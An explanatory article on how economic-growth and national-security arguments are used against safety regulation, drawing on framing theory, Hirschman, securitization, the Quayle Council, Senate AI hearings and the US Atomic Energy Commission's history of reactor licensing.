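# Economic growth and national security as arguments against regulating technology

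## What are growth and security counterframes?

Growth and security counterframes are arguments that safety rules for a technology would eliminate jobs, drive business abroad or weaken the country against a rival. Companies, officials and legislators use them to answer people who want rules because the technology can do harm. On 21 May 2026, for example, US President Donald Trump called off the signing of an order that would have set up a voluntary framework for the government to examine AI models before their release. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". He also said AI was bringing in "tremendous numbers of jobs" (Nextgov, *White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026).

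Growth and security arguments against regulating technology are much older than AI. Versions of them appeared in the Cold War debates on nuclear power, the 1990s fights over exporting encryption software, and the disputes over computer chips.

### Frames, counterframes and denials

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations count more than others. In 1993, the communication scholar Robert Entman defined framing as selecting some aspects of an issue and making them more salient to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it and what to do about it. *The potentials of heresthetic and rhetoric in an open framing situation* (Körösényi, Patkós and colleagues, 2021) quotes his definition.

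A counterframe is a frame that someone puts forward to answer an earlier one. Here the earlier one is the safety frame, which presents a technology mainly as a source of harm that rules should prevent. *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) reports that fear of AI that finds weaknesses in the world's software was behind the 2026 order. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell had called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about one such model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In the remarks reporters published, Trump talked about China and jobs and did not dispute the danger to the banks.

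A change of frame can alter people's decisions without changing their values. Körösényi and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known set of experiments about whether a hate group may hold a rally. Most of the people in them care about both free speech and public security, but those who see the rally as a question of free speech lean towards allowing it, while those who see it as a question of public security lean towards a ban.

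The same researchers, following the political scientist William Riker, distinguish arguing within the original dimension of a debate from moving the debate to a new one, which Riker called "heresthetic". If a government proposes spending cuts to reduce its deficit, an opponent can keep the argument on the budget by replying that the cuts would slow growth and so shrink tax revenue, or can move it to a new dimension by saying that the cuts would hurt the poor. Likewise, a company can argue about safety by insisting that its reactor is safe, or change the subject to employment by warning of a plant closure.

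Security arguments are harder to classify, because safety and security are both about protection. One official can argue that vetting AI models protects banks from attack, while another argues that it leaves the country exposed to China. Körösényi and colleagues call this an open framing situation, in which a single dimension supports plausible arguments on both sides, as when environmentalists argue both for and against enlarging a nuclear power station.

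A counterframe also differs from a denial that the harm exists. The best-studied examples come from climate politics. *Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) collects arguments that accept climate change but still justify doing little about it. Peter Altmaier, then Germany's economics minister, made one such argument without questioning the science: "we can't allow climate protection to jeopardize prosperity and jobs".

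A little notation makes the difference plain. Suppose a technology would do harm *H* without regulation, a rule would prevent a share *r* of that harm, and the rule would cost *C*, with harm and cost in the same units. On a simple reckoning the rule is worth having when

*r* × *H* > *C*.

Someone who offers a counterframe can claim that *C* is larger than the benefit without disputing *H*, whereas someone who denies the harm claims that *H* is close to zero. Making the counterframe's case properly requires estimating both *C* and the benefit, but many speakers estimate only one. Lamb and colleagues treat talk of costs as an excuse for delay when it leaves out the harm of inaction and the benefits of acting. They also find that people often combine such arguments with outright denial.

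### The jobs, competitiveness and security arguments

Speakers tend to combine the economic and security arguments, as Trump did. But the two arguments rest on different premises, so evidence against one may not weaken the other.

The jobs argument is the claim that a rule would destroy employment or close plants:

1. The rule would raise employers' costs or forbid something they do now.
2. Employers would respond by cutting staff or closing plants, and not by raising prices, accepting lower profits or changing their methods.
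3. The workers who lost their jobs would not soon find comparable ones, even counting jobs that the rule creates.
4. This loss would outweigh the harm that the rule would prevent.
5. Therefore the government should not adopt the rule.

The competitiveness argument is the claim that a rule would move sales, investment or innovation to firms in other countries:

1. The rule would bind firms at home and leave their foreign competitors free.
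2. It would make the home firms' products dearer, worse or slower to reach the market.
3. Customers, investors or inventors would therefore move to the competitors.
4. This loss would outweigh the harm that the rule would prevent.
5. Therefore the government should not adopt the rule.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, used this argument when he warned that requiring consent for facial recognition risked "falling behind Chinese competitors". The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, collected that remark and many others like it.

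The security argument is the claim that a rule would weaken a state against a rival or enemy. Where the speaker invokes a race with a named country, it becomes the rivalry argument:

1. The technology adds substantially to a state's military or economic power.
2. A rival is close enough for a modest change in pace or strength to matter.
3. The rule would slow or weaken the home state, and the rival would not accept a similar restraint.
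4. What the rival would do with its advantage is worse than the harm that the rule would prevent.
5. Therefore the government should not adopt the rule.

The Trump administration stated some of these premises in its 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted in Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits, so American companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". This conclusion also depends on the premise that the rival will not restrain its own companies. That premise can be checked, and the AI Now Institute notes that China has toughened antitrust enforcement against its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent, and has built up a body of data protection law.

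Keeping the arguments apart matters in practice because a rule can weaken one without weakening the others. If a rule covers every product sold in a country, wherever the maker is based, it gives foreign firms no advantage in that market. The competitiveness argument then loses much of its force there, but the jobs argument still applies, since a factory can cut jobs even without foreign competition. A country could also lose a military lead while its employment grew.

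All three arguments start with predictions, which evidence can test, and then move to weighing losses, where evidence helps less. Two people who agree that a rule would eliminate 5,000 jobs may still disagree about whether that is too many.

### Hirschman's three objections to reform

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), a lecture he later developed into a book, that opponents of reform have relied on a few standard objections since the French Revolution. He reasoned that openly attacking a goal the public approves of is unwise, so opponents endorse the goal and criticize the means. This helps explain why a company facing a popular demand for safety so often begins by agreeing that safety matters.

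Hirschman used *perversity* for the claim that a reform will produce the opposite of its aim, *futility* for the claim that it will change nothing that matters, and *jeopardy* for the claim that it will endanger an earlier, hard-won achievement. In the notation above, perversity makes *r* negative, futility makes it zero, and jeopardy specifies the content of *C*.

Hirschman also distinguished jeopardy from the simpler objection that a reform is desirable but costs too much. He thought the simpler objection was less persuasive because it requires people to compare unlike things. Jeopardy arguments avoid this problem by setting one form of progress against another. Other writers use the term more loosely. In *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022), a reform produces jeopardy if it endangers any other goal or value, such as economic growth.

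On that loose definition, the jobs, competitiveness and security arguments are all jeopardy arguments. Hirschman's stricter version sorts them more usefully.

The jobs argument is usually only about cost. It becomes a jeopardy argument when the speaker presents an industry or a region's prosperity as something people built over generations and could now lose.

The competitiveness argument is a jeopardy argument wherever the home industry already leads. Often it is also partly a futility argument, because the speaker adds that the harmful activity would continue elsewhere. Lamb and colleagues quote Josh Manuatu, president of Australia's Young Liberals, who said that if Australia stopped emitting carbon altogether, other countries would increase their emissions.

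Trump's version of the security argument was jeopardy, with the lead over China as the achievement at risk. The argument can also take the form of perversity, in which an opponent may say that a rule meant to protect people from a dangerous technology would hand it to a less careful rival and so leave them in more danger. This is probably the most powerful version because, if its premises are true, the rule fails by its own standard and the listener doesn't have to weigh safety against money.

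Growth and security arguments may still be true, and the people who make them may be sincere. Hirschman noted that progressives also use perversity and futility arguments when they are out of power. In a later essay for The American Prospect, he advised reformers to take the standard objections seriously, because the dangers may be real and opponents are good at spotting them. He warned reformers against insisting that "the choice between environmental protection and economic growth is a false one", and against claiming that disaster will follow unless they get their way. The second warning applies to some uses of the safety frame. Lamb and colleagues also acknowledge that arguments for delay often contain partial truths and may be made in good faith.

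A speaker's interests are only a reason to check the premises. In September 2021, twelve former security officials warned in a letter that antitrust bills before Congress could hurt the United States in its technology race with China. According to the AI Now Institute, Politico then found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to or funded by large technology companies. Readers of the letter therefore had good reason to want evidence from other sources, but they still did not know whether the bills would have helped China.

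### Four ways to blunt a rule

An argument against a rule can succeed without killing it. Blunting covers four outcomes:

- Defeat: the rule never takes effect. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on safety documentation and review for the most advanced AI models, after eight members of Congress had written to him of their concern for the state's "innovation economy", according to the AI Now Institute.
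- Delay: the rule arrives later than planned. Trump's administration had issued an AI order by 2 June 2026, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, and in it asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*.
- Weakening: the rule survives but demands less. In early 2025 European officials were under growing pressure to apply the EU's digital laws so flexibly that the laws would lose much of their effect with no change to their wording, the AI Now Institute found.
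- Pre-emption: a higher level of law blocks rules made at a lower one. A federal statute that barred American states from regulating AI would do this, and Joe Khawam, a former State Department attorney, told Roll Call that people use the race with China to "unlock" such policies.

These outcomes overlap, and how a case is classified can depend on when it is judged. For example, an observer on 22 May 2026 might have called the AI order defeated.

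### How to tell whether an argument changed the outcome

Trump's own explanation suggests that a counterframe held up a rule, but some of Nextgov's sources attributed the delay to several technology chief executives being unable to attend the ceremony. Fortune (2026) quoted Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University and former Senate adviser on AI, who saw competing factions within the administration. All of these may have played a part. A politician who has decided for other reasons still needs a respectable one to give the press, such as keeping a lead over China.

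If someone makes a growth or security argument against a rule and the rule then fails, that does not show that the argument caused the failure. In American debates on AI, someone nearly always makes such an argument. Representative Blake Moore complained in January 2026 that talk of winning the race with China had become "commonplace", Roll Call reported. Republicans were using it to call for less regulation, while the Democrat Gregory Meeks used it to call for tighter limits on chip sales to China. Because politicians use the same talk to support both looser and stricter rules, it alone cannot explain why Congress adopts either.

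The argument sometimes fails outright. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, responded to criticism that American technology firms were too big by saying that China was not going to break up its own. President Joe Biden rejected this reasoning in a July 2021 executive order, which called for answering foreign monopolies with more competition at home.

A counterframe caused an outcome if the rule would have fared better without it. Records of private deliberation are good evidence for this, since officials who repeat an argument among themselves have less reason to perform. A change of mind is also good evidence, if an official who had backed the rule turned against it after hearing the argument and nothing else important happened in between. The text of the rule can also help, since legislators who worry about a particular plant tend to write an exemption that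 fits it. If legislators remove the feature that supposedly threatened jobs and opponents fight on just as hard, jobs were probably not the main objection.

Comparing similar rules that faced different arguments is also useful, but only if the cases are alike in lobbying, party control and public attention, which they seldom are. Technology companies lobbied Newsom hard over SB 1047 while members of Congress were writing to him about innovation. He vetoed the bill after both, so it is hard to tell which influenced him. The people who make these arguments also usually have money and access, and might have won with any argument.

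Experiments can separate the effect of a message from the power of whoever delivers it. Körösényi and colleagues presented competing arguments to 2,000 Hungarians in a 2020 survey and found that counterarguments shifted policy preferences, whether they stayed within the original dimension or introduced a new one. But the respondents were ordinary citizens. A governor deciding on a veto must also consider donors, party colleagues and the next election, which researchers can't assign at random.

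## Why do governments accept these arguments?

Officials have reasons to accept growth and security arguments whether or not the arguments are sound. They need private firms to invest, and they are wary of risking national survival. Some governments have also set up offices to argue against rules. People weighing a rule also usually see its costs more clearly than the harm it would prevent.

### Dependence on private investment

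The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account of governments' dependence on business in "The Market as Prison" (1982). As the political theorist Colin Farrelly explains in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (2007), Lindblom started from the fact that a government in a market economy has to induce people to invest or hire because it cannot order them to. If a reform makes investment less attractive, firms invest less, and unemployment or a sluggish economy follows automatically, without anyone intending it as a punishment. Voters blame the government for this, and politicians who expect that reaction drop the reform before anyone has lobbied them.

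The decision depends on what officials expect the firm to do. Suppose that losing a factory would cost a region *L*, and that officials believe it will leave with probability *p* if they adopt a safety rule. If departure is the only cost, *C* from the previous section equals *p* × *L*. If the rule would bring $100 million in benefits and losing the factory would cost $500 million, officials who care only about the total will reject the rule if they think the chance of departure is above one in five. They will do so even if the firm never planned to leave, as long as their estimate of *p* is high enough.

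Jacob Wallenberg, Sweden's leading industrialist, warned before an election of "entrepreneurs leaving the country or electing to do other things". Good Authority, a political science site, treats the remark as a textbook case of Lindblom's idea. According to *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy*, after businesses have won concessions by withholding investment, the threat of doing so again may be enough. The alternative location can also be in the same country. In *Techno-Federalism*, Wu writes that technology firms in both the United States and China gain leverage over regulators from differences between local jurisdictions.

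But many firms that threaten to leave cannot do so. Duck of Minerva's *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* points out that the largest banks in the American market make most of their money there, so they depend on the American authorities as much as the authorities depend on them. Moving a headquarters also doesn't exempt a company from rules on the products it sells. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue in *Structuring Power* that firms' exit options result from political struggles, which implies that governments can narrow them. Governments have also adopted many costly rules, so the fear of losing business evidently does not always stop them from regulating.

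A Dutch tax dispute illustrates both sides. In October 2017 a new coalition announced that it would abolish the dividend tax, which would have cost the government almost €2 billion. None of the governing parties had included this in its platform. Unilever, then made up of a Dutch and a British company, was deciding which of the two countries to choose for a single headquarters, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte told parliament that keeping the tax would lead to job losses. The Central Planning Bureau, the official forecaster, did not expect abolition to increase employment. Rutte persisted for a year against public opinion, and backed down once it became clear that Unilever could not move its headquarters to the Netherlands.

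Unilever and Shell had also lobbied to abolish the tax, so the threat was not the only pressure on the government. But big Dutch companies had been lobbying against the tax for about ten years without success. In 2017 the Labour Party, which opposed abolition, left the government, and Unilever became able to make a believable threat to move elsewhere. Either of these changes could explain why the government then agreed.

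### Threats to national survival

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Securitization is the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. It begins with a "securitizing move", in which someone with authority, typically a political leader or a military or intelligence official, declares that the issue threatens the survival of something precious, such as the state. The move succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it, which may be the public, the legislature or other officials. Leaders can then do things that ordinary politics would not allow, such as keeping decisions secret, conscripting people or suspending rights.

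With safety rules, the exceptional measure is often to skip a review or postpone a requirement because officials think a race leaves no time for it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that in AI policy this framing turns choices with several legitimate answers into yes-or-no questions about national survival. People can bargain over whether a company should give the government 30 or 90 days to test a model, but not over whether the country should survive. The paper also finds that major AI companies adopted the framing when the US government asked for comments on its AI Action Plan. Amazon, for instance, linked national security to "technological dynamism and open markets".

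Secrecy makes national security claims hard to contest, because the people who declare the threat often control the evidence for it. During the Cold War, American officials made policy on the basis of a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* quotes a passage recalling that both gaps turned out to be fictional. President Dwight Eisenhower had photographs from secret U-2 flights that undercut the bomber gap, but he could not publish them without revealing the flights. Critics with no access to classified material are in a much weaker position. They can question the reasoning, but they have to trust the claimant on the facts or risk looking reckless.

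The threat may be real and the secrecy necessary. In a review of 62 academic publications on the idea of an AI cold war between the United States and China, He and Heeks found that some publications that criticized the idea conceded that it rests partly on genuine security concerns. Buzan and his colleagues were explaining how security claims win acceptance, not judging whether they are true, so calling a security argument securitization does not refute it.

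The theory is also hard to apply where the audience is unclear. Trump could call off the signing of the AI order in May 2026 on his own authority, and it is difficult to say whose acceptance he needed. The exceptional measures also do not always favour industry. For example, the United States limits chip sales to China.

### The Quayle Council

A government can also organize its own institutions in ways that favor the case against regulation. The US Atomic Energy Commission, for example, had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. The President's Council on Competitiveness did not regulate anything itself, but it could intervene in the rules of many other agencies.

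President George H. W. Bush established the Council on Competitiveness in March 1989 with Vice President Dan Quayle as chairman. Its other members included the treasury secretary, the attorney general and the White House budget director. In June 1990 Bush gave it the powers over regulation that a task force under President Reagan had held, according to a statement in the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1990). Agencies had to send draft rules to the White House budget office and could appeal to the Council if the office refused approval. Quayle said in 1991 that excessive regulations "threaten the loss of American jobs", and the Office of the Vice President reprinted the remark in *The Presidents Council on Competitiveness Fact Sheet*.

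One rule the Council changed concerned municipal waste incinerators. In December 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed that operators separate out materials such as paper, glass and metals, amounting to a quarter of the waste by weight, before burning the rest. It also proposed a ban on burning lead-acid vehicle batteries. The budget office approved neither provision, and the EPA appealed. The Council rejected the separation requirement, saying it failed a cost-benefit test and intruded on state and local affairs. The EPA then dropped both provisions, and New York and Florida sued.

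In *New York v. Reilly* (1992), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit let the EPA abandon waste separation, finding that the views of the Council on Competitiveness had been important but that the agency had still used its own expertise. The court sent the battery decision back because the EPA had not explained it adequately. The Council was using its authority to oppose costs in general, rather than making a competitiveness argument in the strict sense, since cities' incinerators hardly compete with foreign ones.

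The other rule set up permits under the 1990 Clean Air Act for about 35,000 major sources of pollution. The EPA and the Council fought over whether a plant seeking a "minor" change to its permit had to notify the public, and the Justice Department sided with the Council. The EPA's June 1992 rule let plants increase emissions without public notice, although the agency had 45 days to veto a change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Introduces New Rules for Clean Air* (1992). Representative Henry Waxman, one of the law's architects, said that the EPA's chief lawyer considered this illegal. The EPA's head of air pollution defended it as the cheapest way for business to deliver the law's benefits.

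On the day the EPA released the permit rule, a House committee voted 30 to 18 along party lines to cut off the Council's funding, which the administration put at only $86,000 a year for two part-time staff. The full House agreed by 236 to 183, but the Council kept its funding after negotiations with the Senate, according to *Undoing Quayle Council Damage*, a hostile account by the watchdog group Center for Effective Government. The Council ended on 20 January 1993, the day Bill Clinton became president, as Clinton (1993) recorded in *Memorandum on Review of Regulations*.

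Clinton kept the central review of draft rules. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Clinton Order Lifts Regulatory Review Secrecy* (1993) that Quayle's aides had generally met business advocates in secret, and that Clinton's new order required officials to publicly disclose their contacts with lobbyists and to meet deadlines.

The Council's influence is easy to overstate. The economist William Niskanen, a former adviser to Reagan, wrote that the Bush administration endorsed more costly regulatory legislation than any other since Nixon's. A president who wants lighter rules can also press his agencies directly, so the Council may have reflected Bush's preferences as much as it affected the outcomes. But it did give businesses a second chance, out of public view, to change a rule after the agency with the technical staff had finished its work.

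### Costs with a figure, harms without one

In the incinerator case, an association representing city governments told the EPA that recycling programmes would cost from $100 to more than $200 per ton of recycled product. But the EPA could not reliably quantify the reduction in air pollution. Its proposal instead called it "simply common sense" that burning less of the material that causes pollution would cause less pollution.

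A company that opposes a rule can often name the factory that would close and count its workers. Those workers can write to their representatives, but the people whom the rule would save from an accident do not know that it would save them.

A rule might cost an industry $40 million a year and remove a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of an accident that would do $50 billion of damage. The rule would be worth having, because it would prevent an expected $50 million of damage a year. But an official who serves for four years would hear about the cost every year, while the chance that the accident would have happened during his term is only about 0.4 per cent.

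Environmental and safety groups argued for years that cost-benefit analysis was tilted against regulation because a rule's benefits are often harder to express in numbers than its costs. In 1993, President Clinton ordered agencies to weigh costs and benefits that they could not quantify.

Costs can be hard to see too. If a rule adds a few cents to the price of a product, the cost is spread across millions of customers and no factory closes. An economist from Bush's White House complained in a Cato Institute essay that most members of Congress thought of costs only as direct budget costs.

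A precise figure can also give a false impression of certainty. The EPA cited the estimate of $100 to $200 a ton as a sign of how uncertain recycling costs were. Sometimes a benefit has no figure because it is small. The EPA eventually concluded that incinerators' pollution controls already removed so much pollution that separating the waste would reduce emissions only slightly.

### National rivalry in the Senate's AI hearings

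The benefits of a new technology may be as speculative as its dangers. Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines how people talked about both in six hearings on AI oversight held by a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. Leach classified the 21 witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages from about 15 hours of testimony into themes. Industry witnesses repeatedly expressed three ideas, which senators adopted: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies developing it serve the nation's interests and values. Leach calls the last of these "AI nationalism".

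She found that senators often repeated hopes about AI without the witnesses' caveats. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that his company's tools might one day help to cure cancer and tackle climate change, but that its current systems could not. At the next hearing Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed a call to pause AI development, put a figure on the benefits, estimating that AI able to match people in every area would be worth at least $14 quadrillion.

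Some witnesses cited national rivalry as a reason to regulate with restraint. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators to balance security and misuse concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who ran a company that detects faked media, warned them not to adopt regulations like China's, and contrasted China's state-driven approach with America's market-driven one. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values, and wanted to promote AI that strengthened democracy.

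Gupta's warning is hard to reconcile with the premise that China will not restrain its own companies, because he complained that Chinese rules were too heavy. Leach points out another tension in how industry witnesses described AI, as unstoppable but also so fragile that anything more than light regulation would stall it.

Her study is better evidence of what people said than of how much it mattered. She gives examples but no counts, so a reader cannot tell whether talk of rivalry was more common than talk of harm. She describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but her list places only eight of the 21 solely in that category. Many of the others were academics or former employees of AI companies. The senators also remained willing to regulate. In September 2023 Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed requiring companies to have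 a licence to develop the most advanced AI models.

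## How did the race for nuclear power affect reactor safety rules?

In the 1950s the United States hurried into civilian nuclear power mainly because its leaders feared falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both make the programme succeed and decide whether each reactor was safe. In 1956 it approved an experimental reactor near Detroit despite the doubts of its own safety advisers. Criticism of such decisions contributed to the agency's breakup in 1974. In 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the AEC's safety work, to revise its rules and speed up licensing, citing foreign rivals and American jobs.

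### A race without a power shortage

Forecasters in the early 1950s expected nuclear power to matter eventually but saw no immediate need for reactors. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* (Walker, 2000) attributes the rush to build them to fear that other countries would develop nuclear power first. Samuel Walker was the official historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) safety work.

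Thomas Murray, one of the AEC's five commissioners, spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries short of energy would "gravitate toward the USSR" if the Soviets won it. Officials also worried about national prestige and wanted to show that atomic energy had peaceful uses while hydrogen bombs were making the arms race more frightening.

Private companies were in less of a hurry. Nuclear plants were certain to cost more than coal plants at first, and a management conference concluded in 1957 that the industry was unlikely to offer quick profits for a decade. Officials invoked a foreign rival to justify coaxing companies into a business they were unsure about, whereas companies often invoke one to keep the government out of their business.

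In 1956 Senator Albert Gore and Representative Chet Holifield proposed that the government build six pilot plants itself, each of a different design. Their supporters said the United States was falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. Opponents denied that the country had lost its lead and said private industry would move faster. Both sides assumed that the country should lead. Congress narrowly rejected the bill, but the AEC now had to prove that private companies were building reactors, or Congress might order it to build them itself.

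### The dual mandate

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear technology to private firms. It required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage firms to use the technology and to protect the public from its dangers, a combination called a dual mandate. The AEC also continued to make nuclear weapons.

Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the "great hazard" was that unnecessary regulation would kill nuclear power at birth. Many of his colleagues agreed, but they also knew that one bad accident could destroy the young industry, so promoting it gave them a reason to care about safety too. Walker finds that they considered industrial growth a more immediate concern than safety, though not a more important one.

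The licensing system let them act on that view. A company first needed a construction permit, which the AEC would grant if it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk. Once the plant was finished, the company needed a second licence to load fuel and start it. The two steps gave engineers time to solve remaining problems during construction. But if they failed, the AEC would have to stop the owners from running a finished plant.

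### The reactor near Detroit

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. A fast breeder produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes. The Detroit design used liquid sodium as coolant, and engineers had far less experience with such reactors than with water-cooled ones.

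The AEC sent the plans to its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. The advisers reported privately that nobody yet had enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site "without public hazard". They doubted the company could answer their questions on its schedule, and urged the AEC to do more experiments.

The dispute became public in June, when a congressman taunted the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, about private industry's slow progress. Strauss replied that the Detroit company had already spent $8 million and that he would attend its groundbreaking on 8 August, although the AEC had not decided on the permit. The next day Murray, who was trying to show that the AEC needed money for research, told Congress what the advisers had concluded. The report worried him so much that he also outlined it to Senator Clinton Anderson, chairman of Congress's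 Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The AEC then offered the committee the report only if members kept it confidential, and refused to give Michigan's governor a copy.

The AEC's staff were more optimistic than the advisers because the company had agreed to run tests. On 2 August the commissioners granted the permit by three votes to one, adding the word "conditional". Murray, who had warned of the race in 1953, voted against it.

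Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that "we are doing something that we ordinarily would not do" and said that waiting for reasonable assurance "might delay a very important program". He was speaking to his fellow commissioners, so this is good evidence that promoting nuclear power affected the decision. Vance also thought the chances of solving the problems were very good. He did not mention the Soviet Union in the remarks Walker quotes, and the race probably affected him indirectly, by making the programme seem too important to delay.

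Holifield, who had wanted the government to build reactors faster, called Strauss "reckless and arrogant". So people who believed in the race could still disagree about how much risk to take for it. The quarrel also arose because many Democrats on the Joint Committee preferred a larger government role to private plants, and because Anderson had a bitter personal feud with Strauss.

Labour unions led by the United Auto Workers, many of whose members lived around Detroit, challenged the permit and won in the federal appeals court in 1960. In June 1961 the Supreme Court reversed the ruling by seven votes to two, holding that the AEC could wait to make its final safety finding until it decided on the operating licence. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, called this a "light-hearted approach" to a very dangerous process.

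The reactor started up in 1963. On 5 October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of sodium, and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt, and the public was not exposed to dangerous radiation. The advisers were right that too little was known about the design, but the accident did not show that the reactor would have harmed people in Detroit.

### WASH-740 and the liability cap

In March 1957 the AEC published WASH-740, a study of what a major reactor accident could do. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory imagined a large reactor about 30 miles from a city. In their worst case, an accident would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage.

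The experts consulted for the study thought such a disaster very unlikely, but their estimates of its probability ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year. The expected property damage from one reactor is $70,000 a year at the higher probability and $7 at the lower. This range was too wide for anyone to use the study to work out how much a safety rule was worth.

Insurance companies would cover each reactor for at most $60 million, far more than they offered any other industry but far less than the damage from a worst-case accident. The head of Consolidated Edison said his company would not load fuel at its Indian Point plant near New York until the insurance problem was solved. A General Electric manager told Congress that his firm would stop work on a plant it was already building. These threats were more credible than most threats to leave because private firms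 could still choose not to enter the business.

Congress responded in August 1957 with the Price–Anderson Act, which committed the government to cover up to another $500 million per accident. The act capped liability at the combined $560 million, about 8 per cent of the worst-case property damage, though Congress could vote to pay more. The AEC had at first opposed a fixed limit because nobody could reliably estimate the damage. Anderson wanted a limit to avoid giving the industry a "blank check", and chose $500 million rather arbitrarily.

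The act guaranteed victims much more money than private insurance would have paid, but it moved part of the cost of an accident from the companies to the public. This gave companies less financial reason to prevent the worst accidents.

Anderson used the industry's need for the act to win three safety reforms that the AEC opposed. The reforms made the advisory committee permanent by law, made its reports on licence applications public, and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC accepted them to avoid endangering the insurance.

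### How the AEC lost its regulatory role

Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965 and 31 in 1967, and the new plants were much larger than any then running. Between 1965 and 1970, the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff grew by about half while its caseload grew by about 600 per cent. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months, and one utility executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition.

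Larger reactors also created a new safety problem. If a pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, the fuel would still give off heat after the reactor shut down, and could melt through the floor of the containment building. An AEC task force acknowledged in 1967 that the building might fail. Protecting the public therefore depended on the emergency cooling system, which would flood the reactor with water. Yet the AEC diverted money from research on this problem to fast breeders, which AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg called "a priority national goal".

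In late 1970 and early 1971 researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long. They heated it electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break and turned on the emergency supply. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the break. A real core was 12 feet long and differently designed, so the tests did not show that real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public, and even from the Joint Committee, while it wrote temporary standards. Utilities were demanding faster licences at the time, and Seaborg was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder.

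In July 1971 the AEC lost a major court case over a new law that required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC, fearing delays, had planned to rely on other agencies' assessments and to discuss these effects at licensing hearings only if someone raised them. Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, and the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the AEC's approach made "a mockery of the Act". James Schlesinger, who became chairman soon afterwards, decided not to appeal. He told industry leaders not to expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles".

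Public hearings on emergency cooling began in early 1972 and took up 135 days over a year and a half. The AEC made small but important changes to its standards as a result. The hearings also damaged the agency's reputation, because the testimony often reflected badly on its safety work.

On 11 October 1974, President Gerald Ford signed the law that divided the AEC. Wellock and Boyle record in *Atomic Fission* (2025) that the NRC took over regulation the following January, and that a separate agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over energy research.

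Critics had long objected to the AEC regulating an industry it promoted. According to the NRC's *Our History*, supporters of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should do the two jobs. But Nixon had asked Congress for a new agency after the Arab oil embargo of 1973 partly to speed up plant licensing, and Congress also wanted to bring scattered energy research together. Public trust had fallen too, for reasons unrelated to reactors, including the Vietnam War and fallout from weapons tests.

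The oil crisis probably explains why Congress acted in 1974, and criticism over safety probably explains why it created a separate agency for regulation. The relative importance of the two is uncertain, and Walker calls his findings on the years after 1971 tentative.

One earlier dispute suggests that the AEC sometimes worried too much about costs. In the 1960s critics wanted it to stop nuclear plants from releasing hot water that could harm fish. The AEC said it had no legal power to do so. It opposed bills to grant that power unless coal and oil plants faced the same rule, because nuclear plants would otherwise be at a disadvantage. Congress eventually passed a law that also covered most coal and oil plants. By then many utilities had decided that cooling equipment cost less than lawsuits and delays.

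### Did regulation become too strict?

Many supporters of nuclear power think regulators later made the opposite mistake. Reactors emit almost no carbon dioxide while running, but if costly rules stop a utility from building one, it may burn coal or gas instead. Suppose a rule prevents one expected death every ten years at a reactor, but its cost leads the utility to build a coal plant whose pollution kills ten people a year. The rule would then cause a hundred times as many deaths as it prevents, which makes this a perversity argument in Hirschman's sense.

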